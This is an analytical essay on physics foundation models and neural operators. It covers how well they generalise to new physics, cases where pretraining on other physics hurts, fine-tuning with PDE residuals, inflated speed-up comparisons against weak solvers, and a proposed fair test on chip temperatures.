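A problem can differ from a model's training data in two ways. It can be a new case, with the same equations but a different starting state, shape or boundary, or it can add new physics, meaning a process absent from the training data.

Wiesner and colleagues tested the General Physics Transformer on a new case, flow around obstacles in a region with open edges, where fluid can leave freely. The training simulations had walls or other kinds of edges. The model inferred the difference from the four snapshots and clearly outperformed competing models without further training.

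Their best example of new physics is a layer of hot, thin gas sliding over cold, dense gas. The two mix, and the mixture radiates its heat away. The energy in each small region obeys

∂E/∂t + ∇·((E + P)v) = −E/t_cool

where E is the energy per unit of volume, P the pressure, v the velocity and t_cool the cooling time. The left side also appears in the equations for the shock waves in the training data. The term on the right is new. If nothing flows, it reduces the energy to 37% of its starting value after one cooling time. A network that had learned only that energy stays in the gas would keep the gas hot, so a principle that helps in most fields would mislead it here. It has to notice the cooling in the snapshots.

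The second test of new physics, supersonic flow around an obstacle, was only partly new to the model. The training data included shock waves, which obey the same equations, and obstacles in slower flows. This makes it a good test of Anandkumar's idea that a model can combine familiar parts.

On these two systems, the General Physics Transformer started with much larger errors than on familiar ones, but still did better than its rivals. Across all the unfamiliar systems, it was the only model whose squared error stayed below 1 for 24 steps, on a scale where 1 is no better than predicting the average value everywhere. This shows that the network had learned something transferable, but an engineer would need much greater accuracy.

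Models can also fail seriously on new cases. For example, a version of FourCastNet trained without strong cyclones failed to predict them. Anandkumar writes that standard AI is usually overconfident outside its training data, which is worse for an engineer than an obvious failure.

In *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested five physics foundation models, including the General Physics Transformer, Poseidon and DPOT, on eight kinds of physics. They call the models "conditional rather than universal generalists". In some tests, they kept the same simulations but took the snapshots closer together or further apart than in training. For waves, this raised the average error to about nine times its usual level. The median increase across all tests of this kind was only 1.9 times, so the large increases were concentrated in certain equations.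 More complicated starting states raised the error less.

### When training on other fields does harm

Chu and colleagues also compared networks first trained on other physics with networks of the same size and design that started from scratch. Both then trained on the benchmark's own data. The pretrained networks had used more data and computing, yet they did worse in 15 of the 40 combinations of network and equation, and slightly worse on average. Prior training cut Poseidon's error by 38% on one equation and tripled it on another, a simple model of a spreading population. Larger networks often did better, but a quarter of the results from the medium and large versions were worse than those from the small one.

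Farazpay and Bora (2026), in *When Known Physics Helps Neural PDE Models*, tested whether training on other physics first helps a network learn Burgers' equation, a one-dimensional model of waves that steepen into shocks. Some networks trained first on other physical equations, and others, as a control, on a smooth but meaningless rule. With 16 simulations of Burgers' equation, the network that had first trained on real physics had an error of 18.6%, against 9.4% for one that started from scratch. Training on the meaningless rule made little difference, so the harm came from the other physics, perhaps because it left the network in a state that was hard to retrain. The experiment used only a few equations and small networks, so it can't rule out a benefit at the founders' scale.

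The Fourier neural operator seems particularly prone to this interference. Wang, Xin and colleagues trained one on several datasets at once (*Mixture-of-Experts Operator Transformer for Large-Scale PDE Pre-Training*, 2025). When the datasets differed only in settings such as the fluid's viscosity, the average error rose by 80% compared with separate training. When they came from three different types of equation, it rose by up to 5,000%.

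To fix this, they divided part of the network into experts. Each layer uses four of its 16 specialised experts for any given input, plus two shared experts that it always uses. Fourier layers still handle the waves. The table gives the errors of several networks on six datasets. The second column gives, for each dataset, the lowest error among six small designs trained on that dataset alone.

| Test data | Best specialist | One Fourier operator for all, 10 million parameters | One Fourier operator for all, 150 million | Expert network for all | Expert network after further training on that dataset |
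|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow with low viscosity | 15.6% | 19.1% | 14.1% | 5.3% | 3.5% |
| Flow with higher viscosity | 0.32% | 2.5% | 0.73% | 0.57% | 0.39% |
| Compressible flow | 16.1% | 8.6% | Failed | 0.91% | 0.74% |
| Shallow water | 0.20% | 1,100% | 1.0% | 0.30% | 0.19% |
| Reacting chemicals | 1.2% | 53% | 1.1% | 3.0% | 1.4% |
| Flows in simple shapes | 0.44% | 0.60% | Failed | 0.51% | 0.40% |

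These results give the founders some support. The larger Fourier operator removed most of the interference on shallow water, so size does help, but the same network failed completely on two other datasets. The expert network did far better than any specialist on the two hardest kinds of flow. It did worse than the best specialist on the other four datasets, and was still worse on two of them after further training. It also used 288 million parameters at a time, while the specialists had 25 million at most. Choosing the best of six specialists after the test gives them a slight advantage, but probably not enough to offset the expert network's advantage in size.

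The network's use of its experts also casts some doubt on the idea that it learns physics once. Wang and colleagues could tell which dataset an input came from with 98% accuracy just from which experts the network used. The network seems to store much of what it has learned about each kind of physics in separate experts, and what is common to all of them in the two shared experts.

*AOT-POT* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It adds an adjustable transformation with only 40 parameters to DPOT, and results improved on all 12 datasets tested. When a transformation tuned to one equation was used on a different one, the error rose by up to 99 times. It rose less between equations of the same family.

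### Adapting the model to each field

The natural objection to a universal model is that fields differ in scale, boundary conditions and equations. For example, a chip's features are nanometres wide, while a weather system spans thousands of kilometres.

Scale alone is the least serious of these differences. Heat spreads through a silicon block one centimetre wide in one second exactly as it does through a block one metre wide in 10,000 seconds, if both start with the same temperature pattern. A network that works in relative units can treat them as one problem. Scale causes difficulty when a single problem contains many scales, as turbulence does, or when a material behaves differently at small sizes, as a very thin silicon film does.

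Fine-tuning, which means training a finished network a little more on examples of the new task, can often adapt a network to new boundary conditions and materials. In *Imposing Boundary Conditions on Neural Operators via Learned Function Extensions* (2026), a network trained on 8,192 examples with one type of boundary needed only eight examples of another type to bring its error below 2%. A network starting from scratch needed more than 64 times as many. Training on rubber also helped a network learn how steel deforms, even though rubber stretches far more.

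For a new equation, the PDE residual can take the place of solved examples. Medvedev, Armbruster and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-informed fine-tuning of foundation models for partial differential equations*, started with Poseidon, which had trained on moving fluids, and adapted it to the Poisson equation:

−∇²u = f

If u is temperature and f is the heat sources divided by the conductivity, this equation gives the steady temperatures in a chip made of a single uniform material. The researchers trained Poseidon to reduce the residual without showing it any solutions, and it was nearly as accurate as versions trained on solved examples. This is good evidence for the founders' approach, since the new problem has no moving fluid and no change over time.

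When Medvedev and colleagues combined the residual with a few solved examples, the network also performed better on unusual heat sources, such as spirals and checkerboards. However, these types of source were not completely new to the network, because its training had included examples of them without their solutions. The Poisson equation is also one of the easiest in physics to solve.

Farazpay and Bora found no benefit from other physics, but they did find one from the residual. It cut the error on three nonlinear equations by a factor of 1.9 to 3.4, even when the network had plenty of solved examples. In larger networks, the benefit remained for these equations but mostly disappeared for simple linear ones, which a large network can learn from data alone.

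On a coarse grid, though, the residual made the errors on two of the nonlinear equations five to six times larger. This happens because the grid stores only the average velocity in each cell, while equations for fluid flow contain squared velocities. Suppose a fluid moves at 1 metre per second in one half of a cell and at 3 in the other. The average is 2, whose square is 4, but the average of the two squares is 5. The correct coarse answer therefore violates the equation as computed on the grid, and training on the residual pushes the network away from that answer. The August 2026 model can handle fine grids, which should help, but even 5 trillion points can't resolve every eddy around an aircraft or in the atmosphere.

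Fine-tuning also weakens the claim that Anandkumar made to Dastin. If each customer has to adapt the model, the company is selling a good starting point for many specialised models, and engineers still have to supply examples or equations for each new task. That could be a good business if each new task needs as few examples as Huang and colleagues needed to adapt Poseidon into a chip-temperature model.

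## How the model compares with numerical solvers

Anandkumar claims that neural operators are faster than numerical solvers, can be more accurate, make it easy to improve a design step by step, and reduce the need for physical experiments. Her evidence comes from earlier neural operators. Accelerated Understanding has not published a figure for the August 2026 model on any of these four points. The launch figure of 5 trillion measures how much data the model can take in, and Dastin compares it with language models, not with solvers.

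### Speed, accuracy, design and experiments

In her 2026 essay, Anandkumar says neural operators are 10,000 to a million times faster than numerical solvers. She doesn't say how accurate the solvers were in those comparisons or what hardware they ran on. She also writes that neural operators have "already replaced" solvers in many areas, but in her main example, weather forecasting, agencies still run both.

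A chart in *AI + Science* (Anandkumar, 2023), a set of slides for a US presidential advisory council, shows why a new source of speed would matter. Single-core processor speed used to grow by a factor of about 1.5 a year, and later by only 1.1. A tenfold gain took less than six years at the old rate but takes 24 at the newer one. Solvers have kept getting faster by moving to graphics chips, though, so old comparisons go out of date.

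On 12 November 2026, Anandkumar told an audience in India that speed is only part of what AI offers science and stressed accuracy, according to Hindustan Times' *Caltech’s Anima Anandkumar says speed just part of AI’s story in science* (2026). A learned model can be more accurate than a solver, but only in certain circumstances, because a solver makes two kinds of error. Discretisation error comes from using a grid, and a finer grid reduces it. Modelling error comes from the equation or its constants, so it remains however fine the grid is. For example, if an engineer enters a conductivity of 1.2 W/mK for an insulator that really has 1.4, the solver calculates a temperature drop of about 16.3 degrees instead of 14.

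Measurements can correct modelling errors. FourCastNet learned from a weather record that combines a solver's output with decades of observations, and Anandkumar says this is why it can beat physics-based forecasts. A network trained only on solver runs lacks this advantage. Training on the PDE residual can help reduce its discretisation error, but if the constants in the equation are wrong, the network learns the same mistake. To beat solvers on chip temperatures, Accelerated Understanding would therefore need temperatures measured on real chips.

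Solvers can also improve designs using gradients, which show how the result would change if each part of the design changed slightly. Aircraft designers have done this for decades with the adjoint method, which needs one extra calculation about as long as the original run, however many design parameters there are. Inverse lithography is similar. But adjoint software is difficult to write, and many commercial solvers don't have it for every kind of physics. A neural network provides gradients automatically, and each step of the design search is much faster.

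The last claim matters most to Anandkumar, who argues that slow, expensive experiments hold science back more than a shortage of ideas. But a good solver also reduces the number of experiments. The catheter team could have found the catheter's shape with the solver alone, though more slowly. A neural operator reduces the number further only if it lets engineers explore many more designs or predicts reality better than the solver.

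### What a speed-up leaves out

A speed-up compares one run of a solver with one run of a finished network. It leaves out the cost of producing the training data and training the network. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, recommend that researchers also report how many runs it takes to recover that cost. Their formula amounts to:

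N = (data cost + training cost) / (solver cost per run − model cost per run)

For example, the solver took 146 seconds to simulate each chip package with processors and memory stacks, and the network took 0.82 seconds, a speed-up of 178 times. Solving 5,000 training examples takes 730,000 seconds. If training takes another two days, or 172,800 seconds, and an hour costs the same on either machine, the network breaks even at 902,800 / 145.18, or about 6,200 packages. The solver is cheaper for an engineer with fewer packages to simulate.

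| Packages simulated | Solver alone | Network, including data and training | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.7 days | 10.5 days | 0.16 |
| 10,000 | 17 days | 10.5 days | 1.6 |
| 100,000 | 169 days | 11.4 days | 15 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.6 years | 20 days | 85 |

Making the network faster hardly changes the break-even point, N. It would be about 6,900 with a network only 10 times faster than the solver, and about 6,180 with one that took no time at all. The time needed to generate the data and the accuracy of the solver matter far more. If a coarser solver run that is only as accurate as the network takes 20 seconds, N rises to about 47,000.

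Training first on coarse data can reduce the computing time needed. The July 2026 version of *Coarse Graining with Neural Operators for Simulating Chaotic Systems* (Wang, Bonev and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of this with a version of FourCastNet 3. Training on 40 years of full-resolution weather took 89 hours on 128 graphics chips. Training on the same years at half the resolution, then on five years at full resolution, took about 32 hours and produced forecasts that were about as good. Anandkumar is one of the paper's nine authors.

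A general model could lower the cost to each customer much further. If the August 2026 model needed only 30 examples of a new chip, generating them would take 73 minutes of solver time. With an hour of extra training, the customer would break even after about 55 packages. This saving is the best economic argument for a physics foundation model. But the company has to recover the cost of the original training through its prices, so a customer should add the price to the formula's numerator.

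In some jobs, getting an answer quickly matters more than reducing total compute, including training. A forecaster who has six hours to warn a city benefits from the full speed-up because the model was trained months earlier.

### Speed-ups measured against weak solvers

The solver chosen for a comparison can affect the result more than the network does. McGreivy and Hakim, two researchers at Princeton, reviewed papers that compared the speed of machine learning with that of a standard solver on equations related to fluid flow. They searched the publication lists of 258 researchers and the papers that cite two well-known studies, ending in April 2023. Of the 358 candidates they found, 82 met their criteria. In 76 of these, the researchers reported beating the solver. In four they reported doing worse, and in two the results were mixed.

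McGreivy and Hakim checked the 76 successes against two rules. A fair comparison must use equal accuracy or equal running time, and the solver must be efficient for the problem. Researchers often break the first rule by timing their network against the solver that produced its training data. That solver is usually far more accurate than the network and could run much faster on a coarser grid. For a two-dimensional flow, a grid four times coarser in each direction, with time steps four times longer, cuts the work 64-fold.

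Of the 76 papers, 60 (79%) broke at least one rule. Two more were doubtful, and 14 were fair. The fair comparisons tended to show smaller gains. One of the 60, a plasma paper by Gopakumar and colleagues, reported a millionfold speed-up without matching the solver's accuracy.

The reviewers then repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger solvers. The solver beat the network in seven of them. The table shows some examples.

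| Network | Problem | Published result | Result with a stronger solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier neural operator | Two-dimensional flow | Up to 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| DeepONet, another network that learns operators | Substance carried along by a steady flow | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Learned improvement to a flow solver | Two-dimensional flow | 40 to 80 times faster | Slightly slower |
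| Network for the Poisson equation | Steady fields such as temperature | 2 to 3 times faster | 1,000 times slower |

The Fourier neural operator in the first row is the original one, from Anandkumar's group. The group had timed its network at 0.005 seconds, against 2.2 seconds for a solver, but the solver used a grid of 256 by 256 points and the network only 64 by 64. McGreivy and Hakim used a discontinuous Galerkin method, which describes the flow inside each grid cell with a curved function instead of a single number. It needed only 7 by 7 cells with eight numbers in each, or 392 numbers. The network, running on a graphics chip, was only seven times faster than this solver running on a laptop's ordinary processor.

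A sevenfold speed-up is still a gain, but these were small problems with simple boundaries, where efficient solvers do especially well. The review left out weather, flow through rock, carbon dioxide storage, control and inverse problems, so it provides little direct evidence about most of the founders' intended uses. A large speed-up can also remain after accounting for accuracy, as in the study of car shapes described earlier, where the network calculated drag 26,000 times faster than a solver.

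McGreivy and Hakim also found signs that researchers leave out unfavorable results. In the 76 successful papers, 80% of the abstracts mentioned that the model was faster or needed less computation. The reviewers also looked at 60 papers on physics-informed neural networks, which learn the solution of a single problem and are usually much slower than solvers. Only 8% of those abstracts mentioned how the networks compared with solvers.

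The reviewers emailed the researchers they had assessed and received 15 replies about 23 papers. Seven agreed with the assessment, six disagreed, and two provided more information. The reviewers changed seven table entries in response. The team behind the learned flow solver had already repeated its test with a better conventional method and reached much the same conclusion as the reviewers. Anandkumar also accepts part of the criticism. She writes that physics-informed neural networks are typically no faster than solvers, but doesn't apply the same test to the speed-ups she gives for neural operators.

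### How solvers keep their errors under control

Solvers have another advantage that speed comparisons miss. For many equations, mathematicians have worked out how a solver's error falls as the grid gets finer. With a common type of solver, the error is roughly proportional to the square of the grid spacing h:

error ≈ C h²

With a second-order solver, halving the grid spacing cuts the error to a quarter, so an engineer can estimate the error by running the solver on two grids. Suppose a chip's peak temperature is 83.2 degrees on the coarse grid and 80.8 on one twice as fine. The difference of 2.4 degrees should be three times the remaining error, so the finer answer is about 0.8 degrees too high and the exact solution is about 80.0. A third grid, twice as fine again, should give about 80.2. If it gives 81.5 instead, the grids are too coarse or the program has a bug.

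A neural operator has no comparable rule. Caltech reports that in tests on two standard flow problems, neural operators kept their accuracy at resolutions not used in training. This is useful for moving between grids, but it also means that a finer grid won't correct a bad prediction. If the right answer is 80.0 degrees and a network gives 81.0 on both of an engineer's grids, comparing the two results would suggest an error of zero.

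Anandkumar points out that neural operators are universal approximators, meaning that for any continuous operator, some neural operator can reproduce it to any desired accuracy. But the theorem only proves that suitable weights exist. Training may not find them, and nobody can calculate in advance how much more data would halve the error. Engineers can measure the average error on test cases, but they can learn little from it about a design unlike those cases.

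The solver's guarantee is also limited, since it applies to the equation and not to the real chip. In a chaotic flow, two grids will eventually predict different eddies however fine they are, so only averages can converge. For aircraft and weather, engineers also simplify the turbulence because a grid fine enough to resolve it would take too much computation.

### Whether a small residual means a small error

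A computer can calculate the PDE residual without knowing the right answer, but whether a small residual guarantees a small error depends on the equation.

For heat, the guarantee is good. Let ε be the predicted temperature minus the true one. Subtracting the heat equation for the true temperature from the equation for the prediction gives:

∂ε/∂t = α (∂²ε/∂x² + ∂²ε/∂y² + ∂²ε/∂z²) + r

The residual r acts like a false source of heat in the equation. If the prediction has the right starting temperatures and edge conditions, its error after time t is at most t times the largest residual. A residual that never exceeds 0.01 degrees per second can cause an error of at most 0.1 degrees in 10 seconds.

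In the atmosphere, small errors grow. If they double every T days and the residual is at most R, the limit becomes:

error ≤ R × (T / ln 2) × (2^(t/T) − 1)

Suppose the residual is at most 0.01 degrees per day. If errors don't grow, the error after 14 days is at most 0.14 degrees. If they double every two days, it can reach 3.7 degrees. A residual small enough to show that a solution for a block of silicon is accurate can therefore be nearly useless for judging a two-week weather forecast.

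Training also reduces the average of the squared residual, not the largest value. If 100 points out of a million have a residual of 100 and the rest have a residual of 0, the average square is 1, the same as if every point had a residual of 1. Those 100 points could be the hot spot the engineer cares about.

A prediction can have zero residual and still be badly wrong if the equations have more than one solution. Near a stall, for example, the air over a wing may follow the surface or break away from it, and both flows can satisfy the same steady equations at the same airspeed and angle of attack. Checking the residual would not show that a network had predicted the wrong one.

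### Replacing a solver or correcting it

A company that wants both speed and reliability could keep the solver and use AI to correct it. In her essay, Anandkumar argues for replacing solvers with AI rather than augmenting them. Accelerated Understanding has also chosen replacement, since its model makes predictions without a solver.

A solver of turbulent flow runs on a coarse grid to save time, so it misses small eddies. The usual correction is a closure model, which estimates their effect. Engineers have written closures by hand since the 1960s, and in the past decade many researchers have trained neural networks to supply them.

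Wang and colleagues prove that learned closures have a basic problem because many different fine flows look identical on a coarse grid. The grid cell described earlier, with fluid moving at 1 metre per second in one half and 3 in the other, has the same stored average as a cell where everything moves at 2. The average squared speed is 5 in the mixed cell and 4 in the uniform one, so the corrections should be 1 and 0. A network given only the average has to output the same correction for both. If the two cases are equally common, it learns to output 0.5.

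Closures can still be useful despite this, because the paper's own formula for the best possible closure is an average of this kind. The more serious objection, which Wang and colleagues demonstrate, is that the error of a learned closure can shrink very slowly as the number of detailed snapshots grows. Halving the error takes at least 2^(d+2) times as many snapshots, where d is the number of dimensions needed to describe the flow's long-term behaviour. If d is 10, that is at least 4,096 times as many, and turbulent flows can have a much larger d. An engineer who only wants long-term averages could compute them directly from the snapshots, needing only four times as many to halve the error, and so would no longer need the closure by the time there was enough data to train it.

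The paper also proves a guarantee for neural operators. If the network's error in each step is small enough, its long-term statistics will be as close to the true ones as required, even though the details of its predicted flow drift away from the true flow. The proof relies on a technical assumption about the chaotic system and doesn't establish how small the error must be. The comparison with closures isn't quite even, because the guarantee assumes successful training, while the result for closures counts the data needed for success. The guarantee also covers only averages, which can be used to estimate the typical drag on a wing but not to predict where a cyclone will be on a given day.

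To test the theory, the researchers simulated a two-dimensional turbulent fluid at a Reynolds number of 16,000. All the learned methods had the same small amount of detailed data, a few hundred snapshots from one simulation. The neural operator could also learn from coarse simulations, which take less compute, and from the PDE residual. A closure can use neither. The energy spectrum in the table is the energy in eddies of each size, and vorticity is the local rate of spin.

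| Method | Seconds per run | Error in energy spectrum | Error in variance of vorticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully detailed solver | 525.7 | Reference | Reference |
| Coarse solver without correction | 14.3 | 139.6% | 16.1% |
| Coarse solver, handwritten closure (dynamic Smagorinsky) | 71.4 | 17.4% | 33.5% |
| Coarse solver, learned closure | 96.8 | 186.2% | 11.7% |
| Coarse solver, learned closure with memory | 54.2 | 72.6% | 5.3% |
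| Neural operator without the residual | 1.6 | 50.3% | 27.3% |
| Neural operator with the residual | 1.6 | 13.9% | 18.7% |

The neural operator is 330 times faster than the fully detailed solver, the figure Wang and colleagues emphasise, but that solver is also much more accurate. The handwritten closure is a fairer comparison because it comes closest to the neural operator on the energy spectrum. The neural operator is about 45 times faster than the closure, which is still a large gain. It is faster even than the uncorrected coarse solver because it can take much longer time steps.

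Training on the residual cut the error in the energy spectrum from 50.3% to 13.9%, which supports the founders' training method. But at a Reynolds number of 200,000, the researchers had trouble getting the training to succeed, and they warn that reducing the residual directly may become impossible in very turbulent flows.

The learned closures did badly on the energy spectrum partly because they had so little data. The researchers who introduced such closures used tens or hundreds of thousands of snapshots. The closures in this test still did better than the neural operator on the variance of vorticity. At a Reynolds number of 100, the neural operator was clearly more accurate on every measure, with an error of 5.3% in the energy spectrum against 53% for the best closure.

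#### Hybrids outside the proof

Weather forecasting provides strong evidence that correcting a solver can work. Anandkumar cites NeuralGCM, which Dmitrii Kochkov and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024. A conventional solver calculates the large-scale movement of the air, and a neural network supplies the effects of clouds, rain and other processes too small for the grid. The developers trained the two together by comparing whole forecasts with past weather. NeuralGCM's ensemble forecasts were about as accurate as ECMWF's for up to 15 days, and the model needed far less computing power than a conventional climate model.

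NeuralGCM also shows that a hybrid can provide gradients, although Anandkumar writes that closure systems typically can't. Its developers wrote the solver so that a computer could calculate gradients through it, but adapting an existing engineering program to do this takes a lot of work. The shortage of data in Wang and colleagues' proof is also less of a problem for weather, because decades of records are available. But NeuralGCM doesn't extrapolate to climates very different from today's.

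Wang and colleagues' proof applies only to closures, so it doesn't cover methods like Synopsys's, in which a network supplies a solver's starting guess. Supplying that guess may be the best use of a learned model for a designer who needs a dependable answer. If a solver normally takes 100 rounds to reach the required accuracy and a good guess reduces that to 20, the calculation is about five times faster and keeps the solver's error control. The August 2026 model could also be used this way, but it would be harder to sell with a fivefold speedup than with a thousandfold one.

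### A fair test on chip temperatures

Accelerated Understanding could settle much of this comparison with one well-designed test. Chip temperature is a good subject because it is the founders' main use for the model and the equation is well understood. The test could require the model to predict the peak temperatures of 200 layouts for a stack of four chips to within 1 degree.

The chip maker should choose the layouts after the company has finished training, and some should have materials or numbers of chips that weren't in the training data. A solver would provide the reference answers, using grids fine enough to keep its estimated error below 0.1 degrees. For a few layouts, the chip maker should also measure temperatures on real chips, because the solver's material properties could be wrong. The results should include the largest error and the number of layouts that miss the 1-degree target,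 since a low average error can hide a few dangerous mistakes.

The model should be compared with a modern solver run by engineers who know it well, and this must be a different solver from the one that produced the reference answers. The engineers should try a series of coarser grids, on a graphics chip if the solver supports one, and use the fastest setting that meets the target. McGreivy and Hakim warn against comparing a specialised network with a general-purpose program, which gives up some speed to handle many kinds of problem. That warning applies less to the August 2026 model, which is also meant to be general. The test should still include a surrogate built only for chip temperatures, because a customer could buy that instead.

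Both sides should state their hardware and count the time of every chip they use. Suppose the solver meets the target in 10 seconds on one graphics chip, and the August 2026 model takes half a second on eight. The model is 20 times faster, but it uses 4 chip-seconds to the solver's 10, so it reduces chip time by a factor of only 2.5. The comparison must also count the examples and training needed to adapt the model, the time engineers spend preparing each layout, and any solver runs used to check the predictions. The company and the chip maker should agree in advance to publish the result whatever it is.

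If adapting the model took 6,000 chip-seconds, and each layout took 4 chip-seconds with the model and 10 with the solver, the two methods would use the same amount of computing after 6,000 / (10 − 4), or 1,000, layouts, assuming they were otherwise equal. A designer comparing 10,000 layouts would use less than half as much computing with the model as with the solver, while one comparing only 200 would use less with the solver.
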